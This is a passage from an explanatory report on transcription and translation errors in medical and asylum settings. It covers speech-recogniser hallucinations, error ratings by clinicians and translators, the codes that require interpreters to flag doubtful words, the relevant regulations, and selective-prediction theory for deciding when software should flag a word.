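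The article identifies no patient harmed by an invented line. It reports that a researcher found hallucinations in eight of every ten Whisper transcripts of public meetings he inspected, and that a developer found them in nearly all of his 26,000 Whisper transcripts. These rates are consistent with the 1.4% from AphasiaBank because they are per transcript, while the AphasiaBank rate is per segment. An hour of speech contains about 360 ten-second segments, so at 1.4% per segment it would contain about five hallucinations.

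Vendors have made some changes. OpenAI's November 2023 update helped, and the company told the Associated Press that it uses researchers' findings when it updates its models. NVIDIA added recordings without speech to the training of Canary-1B-v2, the successor to the model that Borodin and colleagues tested. But an update to OpenAI's online service does not change the copies of Whisper that people run themselves. Zolkepli reports that people still download large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival. He also reports that vLLM, a common program for running such models, leaves out several of Whisper's built-in safeguards.

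Anyone running Whisper can add a speech detector, a separate program that removes stretches without a voice before transcription. When Barański and colleagues added sounds before or after correctly transcribed speech, Whisper hallucinated on 21.3% of the recordings. Whisper's own setting for skipping silence reduced this to 14.6%, and a good speech detector reduced it to 0.2%. A detector can't help when the recogniser gets a spoken word wrong.

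### Invented sentences and misheard words

Writing "fifty" when someone said "fifteen" is a different failure from adding a sentence during a pause, when nobody spoke. Koenecke and colleagues consider invented sentences more harmful than misheard words because they can permanently change a reader's view of the speaker, whereas a reader can easily see that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins". But a misheard word is hard to spot when the sentence still makes sense, as in "They did take my brother".

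The checks that expose invented sentences mostly miss misheard words. Comparing two runs exposes an error only when the text changes, and a recogniser may mishear a word as "fifty" both times. The program that Koenecke and colleagues used also required extra tokens and a difference of several tokens between runs, so it would not have flagged a single swapped word.

Mei and colleagues' procedure would have excluded the applicant's missing "not" at the first step, because they class a transcript that only leaves words out as a mistranscription and don't examine it further. The "fifty" error would have passed this step, but they then reviewed only transcripts with extreme scores on a set of automatic measures, and one wrong word in a long answer barely changes those scores. A reviewer who did see the error would still have classed it as a mistranscription, because the spoken and transcribed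 words sound alike. The HALAS instructions exclude such errors for the same reason.

Developers of newer systems sometimes define hallucination even more coarsely. *NIM4-ASR* (2026), a recogniser built around a large language model, is penalised for hallucination during one stage of its training only if its transcript is more than twice or less than half as long as the correct one. Inserting a "yes" into a ten-word answer would not trigger the penalty, although a separate accuracy score could still count the error.

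These audits therefore measure invented passages and, in HALAS, invented single words. Misheard and missing words are counted only in the WER. To count the pivotal words among them, an auditor would need to know exactly what the speaker said, which even human listeners can't always tell. The HALAS annotators often found mistakes in the reference transcripts that came with the earnings calls, and the person who corrected those mistakes marked 14% of the examples as inaudible.

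## Expert ratings of errors in medical transcription and translation

Word error rate (WER) doesn't show which errors matter, so medical researchers have asked clinicians and professional linguists to compare machine output with the original and judge how much harm each difference could cause.

### Doctors' ratings of misheard patients

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, gave two eye doctors 298 pairs of texts, each showing what a patient said and what a speech recogniser wrote. The patients' words came from 21 follow-up calls after cataract surgery, conducted by an AI agent from the company Ufonia, and from 21 mock general practice consultations. For each pair, the doctors said whether reading only the transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. They could answer no, yes with minimal clinical impact, or yes with significant clinical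 impact.

This is close to the test for a pivotal word, but it concerns the doctor's understanding rather than a decision. In one example from the instructions, a patient smokes socially and doesn't vape, but the transcript suggests that he does both. This error counts as minimal because the doctor still knows that he smokes.

The doctors gave the same answer for 79% of the pairs. Most of the errors were harmless, so two people would often agree by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

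κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The doctors scored 0.54, which implies that they would have agreed on a little over half the pairs by chance. They disagreed mostly about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. Afterwards they met and agreed on a single rating for each pair.

Ellis and colleagues then compared 28 automatic measures with the agreed ratings, using Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. WER scored 0.21. The best measure, which uses a small language model to judge whether each version of the sentence follows from the other, scored 0.42. Both scores are probably somewhat low because the researchers left out perfect transcripts, which every measure would have correctly rated harmless.

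One patient with shallow breathing was asked whether her lips were swelling or her throat was closing up. She answered "Not throat", but said she could feel something in her lips. The recogniser transcribed "Not throat" as "not so". The doctors rated the error as significant because the transcript no longer ruled out swelling in the throat, which can be fatal in an allergic reaction. Another patient, asked about nausea, said he had "been feeling fine", which the recogniser transcribed as "it's sitting fine". That error had no clinical impact. The word error rate was 12% for the first transcript and 33% for the second, and the first also scored better on every other one of the 28 measures.

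The researchers also built an automatic judge from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 248 of the pairs to refine its instructions and the other 50 to test it. The judge matched the agreed rating on 90% of the test pairs (95% confidence interval: 82% to 96%). The doctors' own first ratings matched on 94% and 80%, but the doctors had helped to set the agreed ratings. Other models did worse with the same instructions, perhaps partly because the researchers had refined those instructions on Gemini.

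The judge needs the correct transcript for comparison, so it can help a developer choose a recogniser but can't warn a doctor during a call. The 298 pairs also don't show how often dangerous errors occur, because the researchers left out perfect transcripts and deliberately added poor ones. The average WER was 51%. Most of the researchers work for Ufonia, which has an interest in a cheap way to test its own product.

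### Written instructions for patients going home

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran 100 sets of emergency department discharge instructions, containing 647 sentences, through Google Translate. Bilingual translators translated the output back into English, and clinicians compared it with the originals. The software translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. The clinicians found potentially harmful errors in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones. For sentences about medication, the figures were 6% and 16%.

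Khoong and colleagues describe an instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" until the patient could talk to a kidney specialist. In hospital English, "hold" means to stop taking the medicine for now. The Spanish translation told the patient to keep the medicine, and the Chinese translation told the patient to keep taking it. The clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening. As with "buscar" in the Kansas search, the software may well have assigned high confidence to its translation, because it chose a common meaning of the word.

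Other errors began with the doctor's typing. One doctor typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and "stain" became the word for "patch" in Spanish and "spot" in Chinese. Sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes had 2.6 times the odds of an inaccurate translation in both languages, so flagging mistakes in the English before translation could prevent some errors.

Khoong and colleagues had no human translations for comparison. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared machine and professional translations of 34 sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital, divided into 148 passages of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators rated both versions of each passage without being told which was which. They counted an error as clinically impactful if it could delay care, impair it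 or harm the patient. Examples include a feeding tube that became a "test tube" and "changes in sensation" after surgery that became "changes in poetry".

| Language | Machine passages with a clinically impactful error | Professional passages with one |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The machine translations came from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, which is built specifically for translation. The hospital had considered a large language model but rejected it, partly for fear of hallucinations, so these figures don't show how well language models translate. Staff tried to improve the translator with the hospital's professionally translated documents. This helped only in Vietnamese, and the vendor didn't offer the option for Somali.

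Flags would be more useful in some languages than in others. In Spanish, flags on the right words could direct a reviewer to the few passages with serious errors. In Somali, nearly every passage would need a flag, and the hospital would do better to send the whole text to a translator.

Professional translations also contained serious errors. In Chinese, 20 of the 34 professional sets had at least one, compared with 30 of the machine sets. In Spanish, 4 professional sets and 8 machine sets did, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. The raters may also have recognised some machine translations by their clumsy wording, which could have led them to judge those translations more harshly.

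### Language models on the same task

The evidence on large language models is thinner. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (2025), Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency discharge instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. According to *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, their results for Russian were about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of the sets of instructions. The Chinese result is better than the 81% that Khoong and colleagues found for Google Translate in 2019, although the two studies used different texts.

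Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had professional translators rate the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian sets and one of the four Portuguese sets. The translators found no such text from ChatGPT-4.

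That is encouraging, but it rests on twelve short translations. A tool that produced harmful text in one translation out of five would have about a 7% chance of producing none in twelve. The study also had no professional translations for comparison.

The findings for Vietnamese conflict. The translator in this study found nothing harmful in the output of any of the three tools, while Martos and colleagues found serious errors in 41% of passages translated by a different tool. Wu, Mackey and colleagues also cite a study of instructions for pediatric urology patients that found ChatGPT's error rate in Vietnamese unacceptably high. A hospital would need to test its chosen tool on its own instructions.

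*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a small pilot, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet produced clinically acceptable Spanish translations. Reviewers flagged one case because of regional differences in Spanish vocabulary. The interpreters in the pilot reviewed the model's translations but did not produce their own. The paper cites one direct comparison, a paediatric study with a sample of 20, in which GPT-4o's translations were about as good as those of interpreters.

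Companies have since released much stronger models than ChatGPT-4 and GPT-4o, so current models would probably do better in Spanish or Chinese than these results. The results are weak evidence of how well models perform in languages with far less training text.

### Interpreters as the baseline

Speech is harder to translate than writing because people hesitate, restart and leave sentences unfinished. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, took 14 passages from recordings of doctors talking to patients, with every "um" left in. Google Translate's voice mode and trained interpreters each translated the passages into six languages. Other translators translated the results back into English, and a clinician who didn't know which versions came from Google Translate judged whether any errors mattered medically.

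The clinician found clinically significant errors in 28 of the app's 84 translations (33.3%) and 4 of the interpreters' 84 (4.8%). Out of 14 passages per language, the app made such errors in 2 for Spanish, 2 for Vietnamese, 4 for Amharic, 5 for Arabic, 7 for Swahili and 8 for Burmese. In one example, "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning". Nearly all the words were still there, but a patient could no longer tell when to follow the instruction.

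The comparison wasn't quite equal, because a researcher read the passages aloud to the app, while the interpreters heard the original recordings. The back-translators may also have added or hidden some errors. The baseline depends heavily on who is interpreting, since three of the interpreters' four significant errors were in Amharic. The interpreters had completed four-week courses, but none held national certification.

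In a 2003 study of 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families to children's doctors, Flores, Laws and Mayo reported that human interpreters made an average of 31 errors per visit, most often by leaving something out. According to *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a systematic review, 63% of the errors had potential clinical consequences. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies, and one told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic, in her child's ears to treat an ear infection.

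*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* summarises a larger 2012 study, led by Flores, of 57 emergency visits. Of the errors that professional interpreters made, 12% had potential clinical consequences, compared with 22% for ad hoc interpreters, such as relatives or untrained staff, and 20% when there was no interpreter. Among professionals with at least 100 hours of training, only 2% of errors had potential clinical consequences, compared with 12% among those with less.

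These percentages are shares of errors, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2% of Spanish sentences that Khoong and colleagues considered potentially harmful. The better-trained interpreters made a median of 12 errors per visit, and the others made 33. Multiplying these medians by the shares gives a rough estimate of one potentially serious error every four visits for the better-trained group and about four per visit for the others.

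The 63% from 2003 and the 22% from 2012 also differ widely. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study in which raters considered about half of all errors important, suggests that the two Flores studies involved different kinds of ad hoc interpreters. Raters may also have used different thresholds for judging an error important, as the two eye doctors did.

A 2015 study by Nápoles and colleagues compared professional interpreters, in person and by video, with ad hoc interpreters for 32 Spanish-speaking patients. Coders marked each stretch of speech as accurately or inaccurately interpreted, and doctors then rated the clinical significance of the inaccuracies. This unit is better for comparison with machines because it also counts accurate interpretation, so it can show what share of speech went wrong. Khoong and colleagues took their scale of harm from this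 study.

### The claim that models hallucinate in 33% to 60% of translations

News reports have repeated a much more alarming figure. Voss (2026) writes in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* that large language models hallucinate in translation at rates between 33% and nearly 60%. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* covered the same research under the heading "High Hallucination Rates Across the Board".

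*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba and Tianjin University, describes a translation test designed to be hard, because leading models almost never hallucinated on existing ones. The researchers had four language models translate about 4 million English sentences, each into one of 11 widely spoken languages, which produced some 16 million translations. Three other models judged the translations, and when at least two of them reported a hallucination, professional linguists checked it. The final test contains 5,435 confirmed hallucinations.

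The researchers then gave the English sentences behind those failures to 17 models. Most hallucinated on 33% to 58% of them, and one on 84%. These rates apply only to sentences that had already caused at least one model to fail, a limitation shared by the retest of Whisper on 187 AphasiaBank segments.

About one in every 3,000 of the original translations was a confirmed hallucination. The true rate could be higher, because the judges may have missed some. Even so, when Wu, Liu and colleagues measured the rate by text length across the large collection, the highest rate was about 0.24%, for texts of fewer than 50 characters.

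Their definition of hallucination is also broad. It includes text left in English and text in the wrong language, which made up 69% of the hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini, one of the four original models. A patient who received Chinese instead of Japanese would notice the error at once, but an invented detail is harder to spot. For example, when someone wrote that they "got" a television box, one model added that they had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

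The low rate doesn't show that medical translation is safe. The sentences came from general collections of text, and the definition leaves out ordinary mistranslations, such as "keep" for "hold". The rate also doesn't cover less common languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages on which every model did very badly. In many cases, a model's entire output for the medical conversations was invented. Some of it was unrelated to the source, but some stayed on topic, and a doctor who didn't speak the language could easily believe it.

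For the newer *HAT* collection (2026), professional translators marked the hallucinated words in 350,959 samples from 38 language pairs. Developers can use it to test whether a detector finds those words, as well as whether it rejects the right sentences.

### Reports from live use

In *Lost in translation*, an opinion column in the Irish Times, Emerson (2026) presents the use of AI translation in an emergency department as a good news story and argues that if it can work there, it can succeed in most places. The argument is reasonable if "work" means that staff and patients can talk when no interpreter is available, but someone would have to check the translations to show that they were also accurate.

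Studies of voice translation in real consultations have seldom made that check. Feinberg and colleagues found that these studies mostly asked whether people were satisfied and had achieved what they wanted. In one study, health professionals reported achieving their goal in more than 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%. *Beyond translation* reports that even imperfect AI interpreting often reassures patients, while clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance.

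Satisfaction surveys can show whether patients find an app too unpleasant to use, but they can miss translation errors. A patient who hears a fluent but mistranslated instruction to keep taking her kidney medicine has no reason to complain. Hospitals could find such errors by recording a sample of consultations, with the patients' consent, and having a qualified translator compare the original speech with the translation, much as Flores and Nápoles did with human interpreters.

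## Professional and legal rules for words in doubt, and what interpreters do

Human interpreters also mishear words. The professional codes for interpreters in American hospitals and courts, and the guidance for European asylum interviews, require an interpreter who is unsure of a word to tell the people in the room.

### What the codes require

The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), an American professional body, published 32 standards in its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005). Under these standards, interpreters should manage the flow of the conversation, for example by asking a speaker to slow down. They should correct their mistakes, and if they leave out an important word, they should correct the omission as soon as possible. Before asking for an explanation, they should tell everyone present, "I, the interpreter, did not understand".

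NCIHC surveyed 632 interpreters and 141 other people about draft standards, and a large majority approved every standard. This is good evidence of what interpreters think they should do, but the survey didn't measure their actual practice.

In 1995 the National Center for State Courts published a model code that American state courts can adopt, according to NAJIT's *A history of the code of ethics for judiciary interpreters*. Under the code, which Hewitt presents with commentary in *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, interpreters who have "any reservation" about their ability to do the job must report it immediately to the judge or another court authority. Grounds for a report include noise, a witness who talks too fast and unfamiliar technical terms. If the terms are unfamiliar, the interpreter should ask for a short recess to study them. Interpreters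 must also correct any error they discover during the proceeding. Contract interpreters in the federal courts have the same duty to report reservations, according to the website of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) gives the most detailed advice for asylum interviews. Its *Practical Guide on Interpretation in the Asylum Procedure* (2024) is not legally binding, but EU countries agreed on its standards. The guide warns that changing a single word or date can affect an applicant's case. The publisher Frank & Timme, describing a handbook for asylum interpreters, notes that applicants often have no documents, so their spoken account is usually the only basis for the decision. A card of ten rules that accompanies the EUAA guide includes "Flag any obstacle to full understanding by all parties".

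### One doubtful word, step by step

In another invented asylum interview, conducted in Spanish, an official asks what the soldiers did, and a door slams as the applicant starts to answer. The interpreter hears "se llevaron a mi hermano", which means "they took my brother". If the slam covered a "no" at the start, the applicant said that they did not take him.

Under the EUAA guidance, the interpreter should stop and tell the official that she did not hear the start of the answer, rather than pick the likelier reading. She should call herself "the interpreter" because interpreters otherwise speak as the applicant, so "I did not hear" could go into the record as the applicant's own words. She should then say the same thing in Spanish so that the applicant knows why the conversation has stopped.

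Next, the interpreter asks the applicant to repeat the answer. EUAA prescribes no wording for this, but it tells interpreters not to add anything to the official's questions, even examples like "bus, taxi or train" when an applicant doesn't understand a question about transport. By the same logic, she should ask "Could you say that again?" and not "Did you say they didn't take him?" After the applicant answers, the interpreter goes back to speaking as the applicant: "They did not take my brother."

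If the interpreter later realises that she got a different word wrong, she tells everyone that she is correcting herself. In some countries, she also reads the written report back to the applicant at the end, when remaining mistakes can be caught. She must read it exactly as written, even where the official has recorded something wrongly. If the applicant doesn't object to the mistake, the interpreter asks for a break and tells the official about it.

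Whether an interpreter needs permission to raise a doubt about a word depends on the setting. A hospital interpreter announces that she is going to ask. An interpreter in an asylum interview informs the official first, and if a word has several meanings, she asks permission to check which one the applicant intended. A court interpreter needs the judge's permission to explain an interpreting problem.

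Some doubts concern words that the interpreter heard perfectly. EUAA gives the example of an applicant whose word for "brother" can also mean a close friend. The interpreter says "brother", then tells the official about the other meaning. If the applicant's language doesn't distinguish "he" from "she" and the official's does, the interpreter makes an informed choice and tells the official that she had to choose. If the applicant gives a date in another calendar, she notes the date in both calendars and can ask which one the applicant is using. Translation software could put the same kind of information in a note beside the text, including when a Spanish sentence leaves out the pronoun.

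### Weighing how much an error matters

NCIHC is revising its standards as the *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)*. In April 2026, its *National Standards of Practice* page still listed the 2005 version. In the draft's accompanying *Prompts and Examples*, interpreters ask themselves, "Am I fully confident I understand what was said?" They may ask a doctor to spell the name of an unfamiliar medicine. The spelling would distinguish hydroxyzine from hydralazine.

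Under the draft, interpreters who make an error would consider how much the error matters to the purpose of the visit and whether this is the right moment to correct it. They would therefore weigh both how sure they are and what depends on the word, as the definition of a pivotal word also requires. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes the change as a shift from strict rules towards judging each decision by its results.

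This makes sense in a hospital, where interrupting a frightened patient over a trivial slip could do more harm than the slip. But the interpreter has to know what is at stake. An interpreter who doesn't know that "hold" can mean "stop taking" may not realise she has mistranslated it. The court code leaves less to her judgement, since she must correct every error she finds.

### How transcribers mark doubt

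A transcriber usually works from a recording, so she can replay a word but can't ask the speaker about it. Conventions vary between courts, police forces and research fields, but most have one mark for a gap and another for a guess. "[inaudible]" or "[unintelligible]" stands for words the transcriber couldn't make out, often with a timestamp. A word in brackets with a question mark is a guess. American court transcripts often have "(phonetic)" after a name the reporter spelled by ear.

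Conversation analysts, who study the fine detail of talk, put a doubtful word in single parentheses and leave the parentheses empty when they can't suggest a word. If two readings are possible, they can include both. For example, a transcriber might write "They (did/didn't) take my brother", which shows the reader which word is in doubt without favouring either reading.

Software could produce any of these marks and add the time code automatically. The time code may be the most useful part for an official who opens the file months later, because it shows where to listen in the recording. But a mark is lost if the next document leaves it out. EUAA notes that some countries write a factual report of the interview with only the essential information, instead of a verbatim record. A bracketed note of doubt could easily be left out of such a report, or out of the Home Office's summaries.

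### What a guess does to the listener

The Australian phonetician Helen Fraser has studied how reading a guess at the words in a recording affects what people then hear. Much of her work concerns covert police recordings, which are often so unclear that courts give jurors a transcript to follow. In an experiment published in 2011, she and two colleagues used a disputed emergency call from a New Zealand murder case. Listeners rarely heard the incriminating phrase without a hint, but many heard it once the researchers suggested it, and the impression tended to persist.

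Psychologists call this priming. People always use their expectations to make sense of unclear speech, much as a speech recogniser uses the words it has already transcribed. They don't notice they are doing it, so a suggested phrase feels like something they heard for themselves. Fraser therefore argues that it does little good to tell jurors that the transcript is only an aid and that they should trust their own ears, because the transcript has already affected what they hear.

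Fraser works with recordings that are hard to make out, and priming is probably weaker when the sound is clearer. But a system would flag a word for unclear audio precisely when priming is strong. An official who reads "They did [not?] take my brother" and then plays the recording is more likely to hear "not", whether or not the applicant said it.

Leaving out the guess can also influence what an official hears. An official who has read "They did take my brother" will tend to hear a sentence without "not", and even "They did [unclear] take my brother" suggests that there is a word to find. For a fair check, the software could hide the whole passage, play the recording, and ask the official to write down what she hears before showing her the machine's readings. A second listener who hasn't seen the transcript would be better. Both take time, so an office could reserve them for words on which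 the claim depends.

The interpreter in the Spanish interview avoids this problem by asking an open question while the applicant is still in the room. The applicant knows what she said, so nobody has to work it out from the noise.

### What interpreters do in practice

Interpreters don't always follow the codes, according to researchers who have recorded them at work. Sonja Pöllabauer, who later reviewed the EUAA guide, analysed 20 asylum hearings in Graz, Austria, for a 2004 study. The interpreters shortened and paraphrased what people said, added explanations, and adapted to what they thought the officials expected. They also tried to protect their own image and, where they could, that of others in the room. An asylum interpreter is quoted as saying "It is a fiction that I am neutral and invisible" on the title page of the *Handbook for Interpreters in Asylum Procedures* (2022), which Pöllabauer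 edited with the UN refugee agency's Austrian office.

Time pressure has a similar effect in medicine. Brad Davidson recorded Spanish-speaking patients' visits to a Californian hospital for a study published in 2000. He found that interpreters helped to keep the visits on schedule by filtering what patients said, and sometimes answered patients' questions themselves instead of passing them to the doctor. An interpreter under that pressure has a reason not to raise doubts about a word.

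Studies like these can show what interpreters say when they interrupt, but finding out how often they should have interrupted and didn't is much harder. An interpreter who silently guesses sounds the same on a recording as one who heard the word clearly. A researcher could play the recording back and ask the interpreter about each passage, but the interpreter may not remember a moment's doubt or may not want to admit it.

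Reassurances in the codes suggest that interpreters stay silent because they fear looking incompetent. EUAA tells them that asking for clarification is "a hallmark of professionalism and not of a lack of competence", and Hewitt writes that court interpreters should feel "no compunction" about reporting that they can't perform competently. *Medical Interpreting Standards of Practice*, which the Massachusetts Medical Interpreters Association first published in 1996, links asking to weakness more directly. It describes interpreters with good command of the subject as more likely to manage without asking for much clarification, while those with limited proficiency can use strategies to make sure they understand. That may be true on average, but an interpreter could conclude that every question counts against her.

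Interpreters' status also affects whether they voice doubts. In an asylum interview, the official decides when people speak, and EUAA advises interpreters on what to do when an official keeps cutting them off. The same model code that requires court interpreters to speak up about any reservation also requires them to be "as unobtrusive as possible". An experienced interpreter can probably do both, but a nervous one can use the second rule to justify staying quiet.

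The human interpreters whose error rates were measured in the medical studies therefore had a duty to ask when in doubt, but may not always have done so. A machine that copied interpreters' usual behaviour could also learn to guess without saying so.

### Human review of machine translation in American health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current rules in 2024. One of them, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR), requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language". The instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" would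 almost certainly need this review.

HHS reviewed the research before proposing the requirement and, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, concluded that error rates in all the studies were too high for use in health settings. Translation software has improved since then, but the findings for Somali and for several African languages still support caution.

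The duty to review applies to the whole translation. Flags could help the reviewer see where to look most carefully, but a hospital that had a translator read only the flagged words would probably not comply. The regulation also does not require the software to flag uncertain words. The timing of the review is more flexible than the regulation's text suggests, because HHS has told hospitals to review critical documents "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. If a patient goes home before the review, flags on the unreviewed copy could at least help her see what to ask about.

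The review requirement was still in the regulation on 20 July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down other parts of the 2024 rules, which concerned gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* and IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026).

A more recent HHS rule could affect enforcement. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (October 2026) reports that the department will no longer use disparate impact, meaning a policy's unequal effects, to establish discrimination under Title VI, an older civil rights law. The National Health Law Program (2025) had explained that both Title VI and Section 1557 covered unintentional discrimination against people with limited English. Patients may now have a weaker case under Title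 VI when a hospital's translation software fails them by accident. The Section 1557 rules contain the specific duty to have a human check critical translations, and the Title VI change doesn't obviously remove it.

### Speech is less clearly covered

Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* reports that HHS describes machine translation as "text based". A spoken conversation through an app doesn't fit that description well, and nobody can review the translation before the patient hears it. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* conclude that it is unclear whether the rules cover AI interpreting.

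Where a patient needs interpreting, however, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter, who has to follow generally accepted principles of interpreter ethics. That requirement arguably gives legal force to the interpreter's duty to say when they did not understand a word. An app that cannot flag uncertain words would have trouble qualifying, even if it were accurate.

The regulation lets staff rely temporarily on an unqualified adult to interpret if there is an imminent threat to someone's safety and no qualified interpreter is immediately available. A qualified interpreter must then confirm or supplement what that adult conveyed. The exception is for people and doesn't mention software, but the procedure would suit an app in an emergency department. Staff could use the app at once, then have an interpreter check the conversation when one arrived, starting with the passages the app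 had flagged.

### Asylum systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems as high-risk if authorities use them to help examine asylum applications, including systems that assess the reliability of evidence. Developers of high-risk systems must keep logs, tell users how accurate the system is, and design it so that people can oversee it and guard against relying on it too much. A developer could meet part of these requirements with an overall accuracy figure, which would not show an official which word is in doubt.

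The Act may not treat translation software as high-risk. It exempts systems that only do preparatory work, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example. The exemption applies only if the system poses no significant risk to people's rights. An asylum office could argue that translating a letter is only preparatory, but a lawyer for the applicant could reply that one mistranslated word might decide the claim.

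The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for asylum systems, so an asylum office may not have to meet them yet. The Act doesn't bind the British Home Office.

### Interpreters' guidance on AI

In 2024 the Interpreting SAFE AI Task Force, an American group that includes interpreters and language companies, published principles for AI interpreting. They cover the user's right to choose, safety, openness about quality, and responsibility for errors. Openness about quality could include telling people when a particular word is in doubt, though a general warning that the software makes mistakes is much easier to give.

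NCIHC's draft has little on the subject. It advises interpreters to use only note-taking tools that meet American medical privacy rules, and to learn about the AI that doctors use, including software that writes up consultations. An interpreter who knows that software is writing the record could ask the doctor to check a dose in it, much as an asylum interpreter reports a mistake in the written interview.

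### Which rules suit a machine

An app can easily meet an interpreter's duty to be open about who is speaking. It can ask its own questions in a different voice, or print them in a different colour, so that nobody mistakes them for the other person's words. In the 2018 Pennsylvania stop, the app produced nonsense, but an interpreter who had heard only fragments would have had to say so.

Software could also keep a better record than an interpreter does. EUAA tells interpreters to dispose of their notes securely after the interview, so any written trace of their doubts disappears. A translation system could save the recording, the alternative readings and every correction, which would have helped the judge in the Kansas case. But a leaked asylum interview could put the applicant or her family at risk, so an office would need strict limits on who could open the file and how long it was kept.

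Reporting a doubt is harder for a machine than it appears from the codes. An interpreter generally knows that a door slammed over a word, but a speech recogniser transcribes without reporting the doubt unless someone builds in a way to detect it. The machine also needs information about which decision the text is for. An interpreter can follow the NCIHC draft's guidance to consider the goals of the visit because she is there and can find out what they are, whereas the same software may serve a pharmacist and a border officer on the same day.

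Other duties depend on someone being present. Under the NCIHC draft, interpreters should watch for verbal and nonverbal signs that a listener hasn't understood. In the Kansas search, the trooper typed only his own questions into Google Translate, so the software could not detect Cruz-Zamora's confusion. An app that processed both people's speech could detect a "¿Cómo?", and one with a camera might detect a puzzled look. A system that translates a file after the interview gets neither signal, so it can only mark the doubt for an official who may still be able to reach the applicant.

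Embarrassment keeps some interpreters from asking about a doubtful word. Software could ask without that barrier, but the company that sells it has a reputation to protect, and an app that keeps interrupting may look worse to a buyer than one that guesses smoothly.

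## The theory of when to flag a word

An app has to ask about some words, or it will eventually pass on a wrong dose, but it is useless if it asks about every word. Interpreters use their judgement to decide when to ask, weighing how sure they are of a word against how much depends on it. Software needs an explicit rule to do the same.

### The reject option

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces the idea to papers C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories. For example, it might decide which letter an image shows. Chow added a reject option, which lets the program decline to answer when even the most likely category isn't likely enough. Researchers now call this selective prediction. A speech recogniser picks a word from its vocabulary much as a classifier picks a letter, so flagging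 a word is a kind of rejection.

El-Yaniv and Wiener describe such a system with two numbers. Coverage is the share of items it answers, and risk is the average loss on those items. For a transcript in which every error counts equally:

coverage = unflagged words / all words

risk = wrong unflagged words / unflagged words

Suppose a recogniser writes 10,000 words and gets 500 wrong. These invented figures show what might happen as it flags more of them, starting with the most doubtful:

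| Words flagged | Coverage | Errors left unflagged | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 500 | 5.0% |
| 500 | 95% | 250 | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 80 | 1.0% |

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. At one end, the system flags nothing, and its risk is the ordinary error rate. At the other end, it leaves no errors unflagged, which can require flagging a great many words. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for linear classifiers, a simple and common type, a system that must never err would have to flag everything on some data.

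In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested an image classifier with an error rate of about 6.5%. When it rejected the 21% of test images with the lowest scores, its error rate on the rest fell to 0.9%.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. An office can set the highest risk it will accept and flag as few words as that allows, or it can decide how many words its staff have time to check and flag the ones that reduce risk most. Either way, the curve usually counts all errors equally, so omitting "not" adds no more risk than omitting "um".

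### A threshold for one word

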